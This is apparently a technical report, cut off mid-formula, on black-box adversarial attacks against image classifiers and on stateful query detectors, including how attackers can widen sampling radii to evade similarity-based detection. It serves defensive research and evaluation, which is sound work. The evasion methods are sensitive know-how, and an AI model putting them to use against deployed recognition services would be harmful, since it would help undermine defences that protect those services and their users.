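# Adaptive attacks on query detectors in black-box attacks on image classifiers

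## Gradient-estimation attacks, query detectors and what an attacker may know

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes an image's pixels and returns a label such as "dog" or "stop sign". An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. In a black-box attack, the attacker creates such an image without seeing the network's weights, only by sending images and reading the answers, as any customer of an online image-recognition service can. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes such an attack on Google's commercial Cloud Vision service. The service labelled an image that looks to a person like skiers in the snow as "dog", with a score of 91%.

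Gradient-estimation attacks usually take thousands of queries, most of them near-copies of one another. Some defences therefore add a query detector, which looks for this similarity to decide whether an incoming image belongs to an attack. An attacker who knows or finds out how the detector works can try to change the queries to avoid detection, though the changed queries reveal less about the classifier.

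### The attacker's goal and the answers available

Let an image be a list $x$ of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel, and let $y$ be its correct label. An altered image $x'$ is an adversarial example if the classifier gives it a label other than $y$ and $\|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Researchers measure the change by either the $\ell_\infty$ distance, which is the largest change to any single value, or the $\ell_2$ distance, which is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Many of the experiments use an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05, which lets each value change by up to about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Without a budget the task would be trivial, because an attacker could submit an unrelated image of another class.

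An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label. Targeted attacks are harder, so success rates for the two are not comparable.

Attacks are much harder when the classifier returns only the winning class instead of a probability for each class. With probabilities, called score-based access, an attacker who sees the correct class fall from 0.91 to 0.90 knows that a change was in a useful direction. Most small changes don't alter the winning class, so an attacker with only that label, called hard-label access, sees no effect from them. Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on a classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They succeeded on 99.2% of images with full scores, using a median of 11,550 queries, and on 90% with labels alone, using a median of 2.7 million.

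### One round of NES

The score-based attack behind those figures is called NES, after natural evolution strategies, the optimisation method that Ilyas and colleagues adapted. An attacker with the model's weights would compute the gradient, which gives, for each pixel value, how much the output changes when that value rises slightly. NES instead estimates the gradient from queries.

Let $F$ be a loss that the attacker can compute from the returned probabilities and wants to lower; in a targeted attack it falls as the target class becomes more probable. Starting from the current attack image $x$, the attacker draws $n$ patterns of Gaussian noise $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n$, each the size of the image, and sends the neighbours $x+\sigma\delta_i$. The number $\sigma$ sets the sampling radius, that is, how far the neighbours lie from $x$. Each noise pattern then gets the loss of its neighbour as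 a weight, and the weighted average is the estimate:

$$\widehat{\nabla F}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i\,F(x+\sigma\delta_i).$$

The patterns come in opposite pairs, $\delta$ and $-\delta$. The two terms of a pair combine into $\delta\,[F(x+\sigma\delta)-F(x-\sigma\delta)]$, so $\delta$ is weighted by the difference between the two losses. For small $\sigma$, that difference is roughly $2\sigma$ times the slope of $F$ along $\delta$. Directions in which the loss rises steeply therefore get large weights, and the average over many random directions approaches the true gradient.

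Finally the attacker takes a step,

$$x \leftarrow \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\widehat{\nabla F}(x))\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ clips every value back to within $\varepsilon$ of the original image. Then the next round begins from the new $x$.

The ImageNet experiment used $n=50$, $\sigma=0.001$ and $\eta=0.01$. A few dozen random directions cannot recover a gradient with about 268,000 entries, and measuring every entry separately would take 536,406 queries for a single step. The estimate only has to point downhill on average, and evidently it does. The size of $\sigma$ matters more for a detector. Noise of 0.001 shifts a typical pixel value by about a quarter of a step on the 255-step scale, so the neighbours in a batch are practically identical.

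### One round of HopSkipJump

An attacker with hard-label access has no loss to average. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) instead works at the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's label changes. Near the boundary, a tiny change to the image can alter the label, so labels become informative.

The attacker starts from an image that the classifier already misclassifies, such as a picture of the target class, and tries to bring it close to the original $x^\star$. Each round has three parts.

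1. Find the boundary. The attacker searches the line between the current wrongly labelled image and $x^\star$ by repeated halving, and stops at a point $x_t$ just on the wrong side.
2. Estimate the direction. The attacker draws $B$ random directions $u_b$ of length one and queries $x_t+\delta u_b$ for each. Let $\phi_b$ be $+1$ if query number $b$ gets a label that suits the attacker and $-1$ if it does not. The estimate is the average of the directions, each multiplied by its own answer:
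$$\hat g=\frac{\phi_1u_1+\phi_2u_2+\dots+\phi_Bu_B}{B}.$$
It approximates the direction in which a hidden quantity rises fastest, a quantity whose sign the label reveals: the margin by which a wrong class beats the right one. The sum adds up the directions that lead into the wrong-label region and subtracts those that lead out, and what remains points away from the boundary.
3. Step. The attacker moves $x_t$ along the estimated direction, starting with a step of $\|x_t-x^\star\|/\sqrt{t}$ and halving it until the new image keeps a suitable label. The boundary search of the following round then pulls the image back towards $x^\star$, ideally to a point closer than before.

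The search never lands exactly on the boundary, so one answer usually outnumbers the other in a batch. The attack therefore uses a corrected formula that subtracts the batch average $\bar\phi$:

$$\hat g_{\text{corr}}=\frac{(\phi_1-\bar\phi)\,u_1+\dots+(\phi_B-\bar\phi)\,u_B}{B-1}.$$

If all the answers in a batch agree, every term is zero and the batch has taught the attacker nothing.

Chen and colleagues begin with $B=100$ and increase it in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$. They set the sampling radius $\delta$ to the current distance from the original divided by $d$. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, $d$ is 3,072, so the queries in a batch lie extremely close to $x_t$. The boundary search adds only about 18 queries a round at that image size, though its last few are also nearly identical. After 1,000 queries in the untargeted case, the attack's median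 $\ell_2$ distance on a CIFAR-10 network was 0.56, compared with 2.78 for the older Boundary Attack.

Both estimators treat the classifier as nearly linear within the sampling radius, so an attacker who spreads the queries out gets a less accurate gradient estimate.

Some attacks search without estimating a gradient:

- The Boundary Attack of Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, is a hard-label random walk along the boundary that keeps a step only if the label stays wrong.
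- The score-based attack of Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, changes random square patches and keeps a change only if it lowers the loss.
- The hard-label attack *SurFree* (2020) tries random directions and looks for the one in which the boundary lies nearest, as Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, describe it.

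These three have no batch of neighbours to average, but they too move in small steps from one query to the next.

### How a query detector works

A query detector can be pictured as a pipeline in front of the classifier. It first reduces the incoming image to features, a compact description such as a set of hash values or the output of a neural network. It then computes a score, either by comparing the features with those of earlier queries or by feeding them to its own trained classifier. If the score crosses a detection threshold, the detector flags the query and triggers some response. A detector that measures distance flags scores below the threshold, while one that counts matching hashes flags scores above it. In either case, a stricter threshold is one that flags more queries.

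A more basic choice is whether the detector keeps a record of past queries. One kind examines each query by itself, but a single gradient-estimation query is just a picture with faint noise on it, and there may be nothing wrong with it. A stateful detector stores past queries and looks for a collision, a new query too similar to an old one. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, argued for examining the sequence of queries instead of each image alone. A defender can do this only because a black-box attacker has to send every query through the defender's own service. A stateful detector cannot catch an attacker who builds the adversarial example offline on a substitute model and sends it once.

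*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence that attack queries stand out. It found that consecutive queries in three attacks on ImageNet lay 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary images. However, this result applies to those attacks with their usual settings, which an attacker can change.

The store is finite, so the defender must empty it or overwrite it from time to time. The defender can keep one store per account or a single store for everybody. Feng and colleagues point out that a store per account gives little protection where new accounts are easy to get, because the attacker can spread one attack over many accounts.

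Li and colleagues weigh three responses to a flagged query. Banning the account punishes an ordinary user severely for a false alarm, and a well-funded attacker can carry on from another account. Misleading answers could waste the attacker's effort, but they take extra computation and bookkeeping, and the defender must avoid giving a correct answer by accident. Rejecting the query does little harm to an ordinary user, but it stops an attack only if the detector catches most of the attack's queries. It also lets the attacker see immediately, for each query, what the detector decided. For this reason, Chen and colleagues suggest delaying a ban by a random number of queries.

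### What the attacker may know

A claim that a detector resists attack means little unless the reader knows what the attacker knew about the detector. Four levels of this knowledge cover most of the experiments, and the classifier itself stays a black box in all four.

1. The attacker is unaware of the detector and runs a published attack as it stands.
2. The attacker knows the mechanism, for example that the service compares hashes of incoming images, but not the particular settings. Li and colleagues call this a "skilled" adversary.
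3. The attacker knows everything except one secret. In the case that Li and colleagues call an "oracle" adversary, the secret is a random value mixed into the hashes. In the design of Chen and colleagues it is the neural network that encodes the images.
4. The attacker can run the detector, and so can test each query before sending it or optimise queries directly against the detector's score.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) sets out a similar scale of zero, limited and perfect knowledge. Its limited-knowledge attacker does not have the trained detector but knows how the defender trained it, and can train a substitute. The third level therefore covers different cases, because an attacker may be able to approximate an encoder this way but cannot approximate a random value. The defender can also easily replace a random value every day. Retraining an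 encoder takes a lot of computation, and a second encoder trained in the same way may well behave much like the first.

An attacker can also move between levels. Feng and colleagues assume an attacker who starts with no knowledge, not even whether a detector exists, and learns from which queries the service rejects. This comes close to the fourth level because every submitted query also tests the detector, but each test uses up a query and may lose the attacker an account.

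### Why the test must be adaptive

An adaptive attack is one designed or tuned against the particular defence it faces. The need for such attacks became clear when Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors that judge single images and got past all of them. One detector was a network with an extra output class for adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, it flagged 98.5% of the adversarial examples from an attacker who did not know about it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the complete network, including the extra class, they succeeded every time, and the average $\ell_2$ change to the image grew only from 2.05 to 2.26.

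By 2020 most papers proposing defences reported an adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all with such a test, and circumvented every one without needing new techniques. The defenders had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering how it should change for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence calls for its own.

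The thirteen defences were claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the model, so the count is not evidence about query detectors. The reasoning still applies to detectors, if anything more strongly. The standard values of $\sigma$ and $\delta$ suit an attacker who wants accurate estimates from few queries and does not need to avoid detection. Success in a test at those values shows only that the detector catches attackers who are not trying to evade it. One successful adaptive attack is enough to refute a claim of security against attackers with that level of knowledge, but a failed attack does not establish the claim, because the attack may have been poor.

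### Detected, and successful all the same

The word "detected" can refer to two measurements. The detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags at least once before they finish. Detection coverage is the share of an attack's individual queries that it flags. The attack success rate is a separate measurement, the share of attempts that end in an adversarial example within the perturbation and query budgets. All three mean little without the false positive rate, the share of ordinary users' queries that the detector flags, because a detector that flags every query has perfect coverage.

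Detection rate, coverage and attack success can differ widely, as they did in the first experiment of Chen and colleagues. They ran the unmodified Boundary Attack against their own stateful detector on CIFAR-10. The attack took 14,720 queries on average, set off the detector 288 times, and succeeded in 100% of attempts. One alarm in about 51 queries is close to the detector's maximum rate, because it needs 50 stored queries for its comparison and clears its store after an alarm. The detection rate was 100% and the coverage about 2%, but the detector did not prevent any attack from succeeding. It did make the attacker use some 288 accounts for one image, and whether that deters anyone depends on what an account costs.

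Rejecting the flagged queries would hardly have changed the outcome. At 2% coverage, an attacker who needs 100 answers for a HopSkipJump gradient estimate loses two and can query two more directions to replace them. Li and colleagues tested rejection on the same detector with five attacks, and persistent attackers still succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. At 98% coverage, the attacker would get only two answers from the same batch, and a gradient estimate from two directions in 3,072 dimensions is close to useless.

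## Why evading the threshold makes gradient estimates worse

When a detector matches an attacker's near-identical queries, the attacker can increase the sampling radius to spread them out, or continue and lose the queries that the detector rejects. Both choices make the gradient estimate worse. A defender can respond to wider spacing with a stricter threshold, but the detector then flags more ordinary users. Whether a detector stops attacks or only makes them harder depends on how quickly the gradient estimate worsens and how quickly false positives increase.

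To compare the radius across attacks, we express it as a Euclidean distance. In NES and other attacks that use Gaussian noise, $\sigma$ is the typical change to a single pixel value, so a query lies about $\sigma\sqrt d$ from the current image. For a CIFAR-10 image, $\sqrt d$ is about 55, so $\sigma=0.05$ puts the query about 2.8 away. HopSkipJump's $\delta$ is already a Euclidean distance and needs no conversion.

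### A wide radius measures the wrong slope

With enough queries, the NES average approaches the gradient of a smoothed loss,

$$F_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}\,[F(x+\sigma u)],$$

where $u$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The gradient of $F_\sigma$ at $x$ equals the average of the true gradients at all the possible neighbours. If the loss is a straight slope, those gradients are all the same and the radius makes no difference. If the loss bends, they differ from the gradient at $x$, and more so further out.

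For example, the one-dimensional function $F(x)=x^3$ has zero slope at $x=0$. Smoothing turns it into $x^3+3\sigma^2x$, so the attacker measures a slope of $3\sigma^2$ there instead, and doubling the radius $\sigma$ quadruples this error. Smoothing $F(x)=x^2$ only adds the constant $\sigma^2$, which leaves the slope unchanged. The bias therefore comes from changes in curvature.

Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, bound this bias for functions whose returned values may be slightly wrong. Let $L$ be the most that the gradient can change per unit of distance, and let $e$ be the largest error in any returned value. Then

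$$\|\nabla F_\sigma(x)-\nabla F(x)\|\ \le\ \sqrt d\,L\,\sigma+\frac{\sqrt d\,e}{\sigma}.$$

The first term comes from averaging over neighbours. Their average distance is at most $\sigma\sqrt d$, and the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The second term grows as the radius shrinks and matters when the radius is very small.

A wide radius also makes the estimate vary more from one batch to the next. In Berahas and colleagues' bound on the variance, the contribution of curvature grows with $\sigma^2d^2$ when the attacker compares each neighbour with the centre, and with $\sigma^4d^3$ when the attacker compares opposite pairs. Averaging over more directions reduces this variance but not the bias.

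Hard-label attacks have a bias of their own, because they treat a curved boundary as flat. Let $S$ be the hidden margin by which a wrong class beats the right one, so that $S=0$ on the boundary, and let $L$ now limit how fast the gradient of $S$ changes. In their analysis of HopSkipJump, Chen and colleagues prove that at a boundary point $x_t$

$$\cos\angle\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat g],\,\nabla S(x_t)\big)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{9L^2\delta^2d^2}{8\,\|\nabla S(x_t)\|_2^2}.$$

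A cosine of 1 means the expected estimate points in the same direction as the true gradient, and 0 means it is perpendicular. The bound applies to the average over infinitely many queries, so it covers only bias.

The proof bounds the effect of queries with misleading labels. Moving from $x_t$ by $\delta u$, where $u$ has length one, changes the margin by a linear term, $\delta\,\nabla S^{\mathsf T}u$, plus a curvature term of size at most $\tfrac12L\delta^2$. The label can be misleading, meaning that it disagrees with the sign of the linear term, only if the curvature term is the larger of the two, which requires $|\nabla S^{\mathsf T}u|<\tfrac12L\delta$. The directions that satisfy this inequality form a band around the equator of the unit sphere, where $u$ is almost perpendicular to the gradient. If the band contains a fraction $p$ of all directions, it shifts the expected estimate by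 at most $3p$.

Even a small band can matter because the signal is weak. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all random directions are nearly perpendicular to any given one, so even a perfectly flat boundary yields an expected estimate of length only about 0.014. A band containing half a percent of the directions could in the worst case cancel it. Because so many directions are nearly perpendicular, the band also fills up quickly as it widens, which is where the factor $d^2$ comes from. Chen and colleagues make $\delta$ proportional to $1/d$ so that the bound does not get worse as images get larger.

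The theorem guarantees a positive cosine only while $\delta$ is below about $0.94\,\|\nabla S\|/(Ld)$. At larger radii, the cosine may still be positive.

### How much attackers lose in practice

Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump's gradient estimates with the true gradient of a CIFAR-10 network, using radii from one hundredth to one hundred times their chosen value. The chosen radius gave the highest average cosine similarity.

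A second experiment suggests that an attacker has more room to widen the radius than this result implies. In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) adapted HopSkipJump to classifiers that give random answers, and they wanted the largest radius that did not worsen the attack on deterministic ones. They varied the radius from the usual $1/d$ of the current distance to the original image up to the whole of that distance, and found that the size of the final perturbation hardly changed over several orders of magnitude of the radius. They settled on $\sqrt d/100$ of the distance, which for CIFAR-10 is 0.55 of the distance, or about 1,700 times the usual radius.

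The two results are compatible, because Chen and colleagues judged single estimates while Simon-Gabriel and colleagues judged the finished attack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also stopped the boundary search earlier, in proportion to the larger radius. An attack can apparently use estimates with much lower cosine similarity to the true gradient and still end with about the same result. This is a problem for a detector that relies on attackers needing tiny radii.

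Detection is easier than the factor of 1,700 suggests, because this radius is a fraction of a distance that shrinks during the attack. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the ordinary HopSkipJump attack reached a median distance of 0.21 on CIFAR-10 after 5,000 queries, which would make the radius about 0.12 (0.55 × 0.21). The queries therefore get closer together again late in the attack, so a detector with a fixed distance threshold might miss the early rounds and catch the late ones, unless the attacker stops as soon as the image is within the perturbation budget.

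Increasing the radius had a clearer effect on score-based attacks on larger images. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, raised it from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet. The failure rate rose from 5.1% to 22.8% for NES and from 5.0% to 25.7% for the Bandit attack, a relative of NES that carries information over from earlier gradient estimates. Ilyas and colleagues used a radius of 0.001, so NES failed on few images at ten times its standard radius and still succeeded on about three images in four at fifty times. The search-based Square Attack needed twice as many queries on average when Qin and colleagues raised its size parameter from 0.3 to 0.5.

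### Why the smallest radius is not the best either

A smaller radius reduces bias, but other problems limit how small an attacker can usefully make it, even with no detector to evade.

Part of the reason is how the estimate is calculated. Suppose the attacker weights each noise pattern by only $F(x+\sigma u)/\sigma$. On a flat loss with the value 2 and a radius of 0.001, every pattern gets the weight 2,000, although the slope is zero. The patterns cancel on average, but any finite batch leaves a large random remainder. Berahas and colleagues note that the variance of this formula grows without bound as the radius goes to zero, and *Derivative-Free Optimization via Adaptive Sampling Strategies* (2024) makes the same point about the size of the estimate. Subtracting the loss at $x$ as a baseline removes the problem. The opposite pairs in NES have the same effect, because the part that the two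 losses share cancels.

HopSkipJump has a similar problem when its boundary search stops too far from the boundary for most queries to cross it, so that almost all of them land on the same side. In $d = 3{,}072$ dimensions, a query at distance $\delta$ from the stopping point typically moves only $\delta/\sqrt d$ towards or away from the boundary. If the stopping point is three times that far from the boundary, an inequality used by Chen and colleagues implies that fewer than 1% of the queries cross it, so a batch of 100 may all land on the same side. They prove that subtracting the batch average reduces the variance of the gradient estimate once the imbalance between the two sides exceeds roughly $1/\sqrt B$, where $B$ is the batch size. In their measurements, this helped most when $\delta$ was badly chosen.

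A baseline does not reduce the effect of errors in the answers. The term $\sqrt d\,e/\sigma$ in the bound of Berahas and colleagues grows without limit as the radius shrinks, because the attacker divides a fixed error by the radius. If a service rounds its scores to two decimals and the loss equals the score, $e$ is 0.005. On a CIFAR-10 image, the term is then about 277 at $\sigma=0.001$ and about 5.5 at $\sigma=0.05$. The whole bound is smallest at a radius of $\sqrt{e/L}$, which increases as the answers get noisier.

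Hard-label attacks are even more sensitive to noise. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues made a classifier for handwritten digits return a random wrong label 5% of the time, HopSkipJump's median perturbation more than tripled. Part of the damage occurs in the boundary search, where one wrong answer can send the search to the wrong place. The tiny radius adds to the damage when the label is itself a random draw from the classifier's probabilities. Both labels have probabilities near one half close to the boundary, so queries bunched together there get almost random answers, while queries further out get clearer ones.

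Some defenders create this noise on purpose. The defence of Qin and colleagues adds Gaussian noise of size $\nu$ to every incoming image. Their bound on the number of queries an attack needs grows with $(\nu/\mu+0.71)^2$, where $\mu$ is the attacker's radius. The bound is about 11 times higher when $\mu$ is a fifth of $\nu$ than when the two are equal. When both were 0.01, NES almost never failed.

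A noise defence and a query detector therefore partly work against each other. Noise gives the attacker a reason to widen the radius, and a wider radius also helps queries pass a similarity check. The other standard response to noise is to send the same image many times and average the results, but a stateful detector blocks this easily because identical images are the simplest collisions to find.

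### Rejected queries shrink the sample

An attacker who keeps the small radius loses queries to rejection instead. How much a smaller batch hurts is easiest to calculate for a linear loss $F(x)=a^{\mathsf T}x$, whose gradient is $a$ everywhere. This removes all bias. With $n$ Gaussian directions and a baseline, the estimate is

$$g=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a^{\mathsf T}u_i)\,u_i .$$

Its average is $a$. Berahas and colleagues give the identity $\mathbb{E}[(a^{\mathsf T}u)^2uu^{\mathsf T}]=\|a\|^2I+2aa^{\mathsf T}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Adding up the diagonal entries gives the average squared length of one term, $(d+2)\|a\|^2$. For the average of $n$ terms this becomes

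$$\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2=\|a\|^2\Big(1+\frac{d+1}{n}\Big).$$

The part of $g$ that points along $a$ has length about $\|a\|$, and everything else is random error. The cosine is the ratio of the useful length to the total length:

$$\cos\angle(g,a)\approx\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+d+1}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+d}}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, 100 answered queries give a cosine of $\sqrt{100/3172}\approx0.18$ between the estimated and true gradients, an angle of about 80 degrees. The random error is 5.5 times as long as the true gradient. If a detector rejects 94 of the 100 queries, the remaining six give a cosine of $\sqrt{6/3078}\approx0.04$, an angle of more than 87 degrees. The radius does not appear in the formula because it makes no difference when the loss is linear.

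Labels give somewhat less information about the gradient than scores. For points on a flat boundary, the formula of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues amounts to replacing $n$ by $0.64\,(1-2q)^2\,n$, where $q$ is the probability that an answer is flipped. If no answers are flipped, 100 label queries are therefore as informative as 64 exact scores and give a cosine of 0.14. At $q=0.5$ they give no information, and *PredCoin* (Guo, Yadlapalli and colleagues, 2021) exploits this by randomising the answers to suspected attack queries.

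An attack may still succeed with a cosine of 0.04. The linear formula gives a cosine of only about 0.01 for the ImageNet attack of Ilyas and colleagues, which used 25 opposite pairs a round. That attack nearly always succeeded, in a median of about 230 rounds.

A short calculation shows why small cosines suffice. If the attacker takes a step of length $\eta$ in a direction whose cosine with the downhill direction is $c$, the loss falls by at least $\eta c\,\|\nabla F\|-\tfrac12L\eta^2$. The best step length is $c\,\|\nabla F\|/L$, which guarantees a fall of $c^2\|\nabla F\|^2/(2L)$. Since $c^2\approx n/(n+d)$, the progress per answered query is proportional to $1/(n+d)$. This factor is 1/3172 for batches of 100 and 1/3078 for batches of six, so the small batches make slightly more progress per answered query.

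The experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues are consistent with this. When they made HopSkipJump's batches up to five times larger, each round made more progress, but the result for a given total number of queries stayed about the same. They did not test smaller batches than usual, for which the calculation is too favorable to the attacker. Six-query batches need about 17 times as many rounds, with steps a quarter as long. The boundary search alone would take three times as many queries per round as the six used to estimate the gradient, and the detector can also reject some of the search queries.

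Rejection thus mainly increases the number of queries the attacker must send. If a share $\kappa$ of the attack's queries is rejected, the attacker must send $1/(1-\kappa)$ times as many to get the same number of answers, which is twice as many at 50% coverage and 50 times as many at 98%. A wider radius lowers $\kappa$ but also makes each answer less useful. The best radius for the attacker balances these two effects and depends on the detector.

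### What a stricter threshold costs the defender

A defender can respond to wider spacing by raising the distance below which two images count as too similar. This catches more attack queries but also more pairs of ordinary images. For example, someone with no bad intent may upload several nearly identical frames of one video. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) lists unexpected similarity between ordinary queries as a basic weakness of detectors that compare images pair by pair.

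In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) tried to formalize this conflict in theorems. They write $\beta$ for the sampling radius, $\alpha^{fp}$ for the false positive rate and $\alpha^{det}$ for the probability that the detector flags a given attack query, which this report calls detection coverage.

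The first theorem concerns a toy detector that rounds every pixel value to the nearest whole number, on a scale where the rounding bins have width 1. It flags a query if all the rounded values match those of an earlier query. Each ordinary image is drawn from its own Gaussian distribution, centred on a whole-number point $p$. An image counts as a false positive if it rounds to any point other than $p$. The attacker takes an ordinary image $x$ and sends $x+\beta u$.

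The detector misses this query if noise carries it out of the bin that holds $x$. The chance of a miss is at least the chance that $x$ lies in its own bin, which is $1-\alpha^{fp}$, times the chance that the noise then carries it out. The second chance is lowest when $x$ sits in the exact middle of the bin, so the middle gives a safe lower limit. The printed theorem is

$$\alpha^{det}\ \le\ 1-\big(2-2\Phi(0.5/\beta)\big)^d\,(1-\alpha^{fp}),$$

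where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below $z$.

The power of $d$ is in the wrong place. The quantity $2-2\Phi(0.5/\beta)$ is the probability that a single pixel value moves by more than half a bin, so its $d$-th power is the probability that all of them do. One is enough to leave the bin. The correct probability is $1-(2\Phi(0.5/\beta)-1)^d$, and the theorem should read

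$$\alpha^{det}\ \le\ 1-\Big[1-\big(2\Phi(0.5/\beta)-1\big)^d\Big](1-\alpha^{fp}).$$

The printed version is still true, because it understates the chance of escape and so only sets the ceiling on detection too high. But it is very loose. With $d=3{,}072$ and a false positive rate of 1%, its ceiling stays above 99% until the noise is more than 250 bins wide. The corrected ceiling falls from 99.8% to 1% as the radius grows from a tenth to a fifth of one bin:

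| Sampling radius, in bin widths | Chance that the noise leaves the central bin | Corrected ceiling on detection | Printed ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 0.125 | 18% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.2 | nearly 100% | 1% | 100% |

Exact matching is thus extremely brittle in high dimensions. But the theorem shows less about false positives than the paper suggests, because the false positive rate enters only through the factor $1-\alpha^{fp}$. Lowering that rate from 1% to 0.1% changes the upper bound by less than one percentage point.

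### The general theorem

The second theorem allows any detector that computes features $H(x)$ and flags a query whose features lie within a distance $\tau$ of an earlier query's. A larger $\tau$ is therefore a stricter threshold. The features must follow distances between images to within two constants:

$$K_L\|x_1-x_2\|\ \le\ \|H(x_1)-H(x_2)\|\ \le\ K_U\|x_1-x_2\|.$$

A large ratio $K_U/K_L$ means the features stretch some differences between images far more than others. A defender wants the features to stretch differences between unrelated photographs and shrink those caused by noise.

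The proof has three steps.

1. The detector flags an attack query only if its features move by at most $\tau$. They move by at least $K_L$ times the length of the noise, so this requires $\|\beta u\|\le\tau/K_L$.
2. Two ordinary images certainly collide if they lie within $\tau/K_U$ of each other. Let $M$ be the mean distance between ordinary images. Markov's inequality, which says that a positive quantity exceeds $t$ with a probability of at most its mean divided by $t$, then gives $1-\alpha^{fp}\le K_UM/\tau$. Hence $\tau\le K_UM/(1-\alpha^{fp})$.
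3. Putting this limit on $\tau$ into the first step leaves only the length of a Gaussian vector, whose distribution is known:

$$\alpha^{det}\ \le\ \frac{1}{\Gamma(d/2)}\,\gamma\!\left(\frac d2,\ \frac{r^2}{2}\right),\qquad r=\frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{\beta}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\alpha^{fp}}.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, $\gamma$ is the incomplete gamma function, and the right-hand side is the probability that a $d$-dimensional standard Gaussian noise vector has length at most $r$.

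With $\beta=0.05$ on CIFAR-10, the length of the noise is almost always within 0.1 of 2.8. The theorem therefore limits detection only if $(K_U/K_L)\,M/(1-\alpha^{fp})$ is about 2.8 or less. Since $K_U/K_L$ is at least 1, $M$ would have to be that small too, which means that two unrelated photographs would have to differ by only about 0.05 per pixel value, or 13 on the 0–255 scale.

Real photographs differ far more. Hooda and colleagues give no figure for $M$, but if a pixel's value has a standard deviation across images of a quarter of its range, the typical distance between two images is about 20. The ceiling on detection is then effectively 100%. It would begin to limit detection at a radius of about 0.35, where the noise changes an image as much as replacing it with another would.

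Markov's inequality weakens the result because it uses only the mean distance, while a defender who wants few false positives has to worry about the closest pairs of ordinary images. Replacing $M/(1-\alpha^{fp})$ with the distance below which a share $\alpha^{fp}$ of ordinary pairs lie gives a sharper result by the same proof. In a collection with many near-duplicates, this distance can be very small, and catching attackers then conflicts with avoiding false positives.

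The theorem differs from working detectors in two further ways. First, its $\alpha^{fp}$ is the chance that one pair of ordinary images collides, but a stateful detector compares each query with its whole store. If one pair in a million collides and the store holds a million unrelated images, about 63% of ordinary queries will collide with something, assuming that the comparisons are independent. Second, any continuous $H$ that compresses images into fewer numbers must give some different images identical features, so $K_L=0$ and the bound is vacuous.

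### Testing the trade-off on two detectors

The experiments of Hooda and colleagues do not depend on the proofs. They used the features of two detectors, Blacklight and PIHA (a 2023 design that also compares image fingerprints). They measured false positives on one million images each from ImageNet and TinyImages, a collection of nearly 80 million small pictures from which CIFAR-10 was selected. PIHA was so slow to compute on ImageNet that they used 100,000 images there and extrapolated. They measured detection by adding Gaussian noise to 100 images. They repeated this for four radii and a range of thresholds.

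In every setting, higher detection necessarily came with more false positives, because a threshold that counts fewer pairs of queries as different flags more attack queries and more benign ones. The tradeoff worsened as the radius $\beta$ grew, so the defender had to accept more false positives to keep detection constant. On ImageNet, both detectors did badly once $\beta$ exceeded 0.01, the radius at which NES failed on only about 5% of images in the experiment of Qin and colleagues. On the small images, PIHA reached higher detection than Blacklight.

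Hooda and colleagues also looked for the effect of $K_U/K_L$. They paired images with noisy copies ($\beta=0.01$) to make 10,000 pairs, and for each pair divided the distance between the features by the distance between the images. On ImageNet, these ratios varied more for PIHA than for Blacklight, which they interpreted as a larger $K_U/K_L$. PIHA also had the better detection curve.

This is weak evidence for the theorem. A larger ratio raises only an upper bound, which a detector may not come close to reaching. The comparison covers only two detectors, and their features use different scales, so a wider spread of quotients need not mean a larger ratio between the extremes. All the pairs also differ only by noise, so they can't show the useful property, which is a contrast between noise and the differences among ordinary photographs.

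The last question in their study is what the larger radius does to the attack itself. Their theorem on this point is wrong as printed. It concerns $\|G\nabla\|$, where $\nabla$ is the true gradient and $G$ is a matrix with $k$ rows of Gaussian noise of size $\beta$, one for each query. The theorem asserts that this length lies within a fraction $\epsilon$ of $\|\nabla\|$ with a probability of at least

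$$1-2\exp\!\Big(-k-\frac{1+\epsilon}{2\beta^2}\Big).$$

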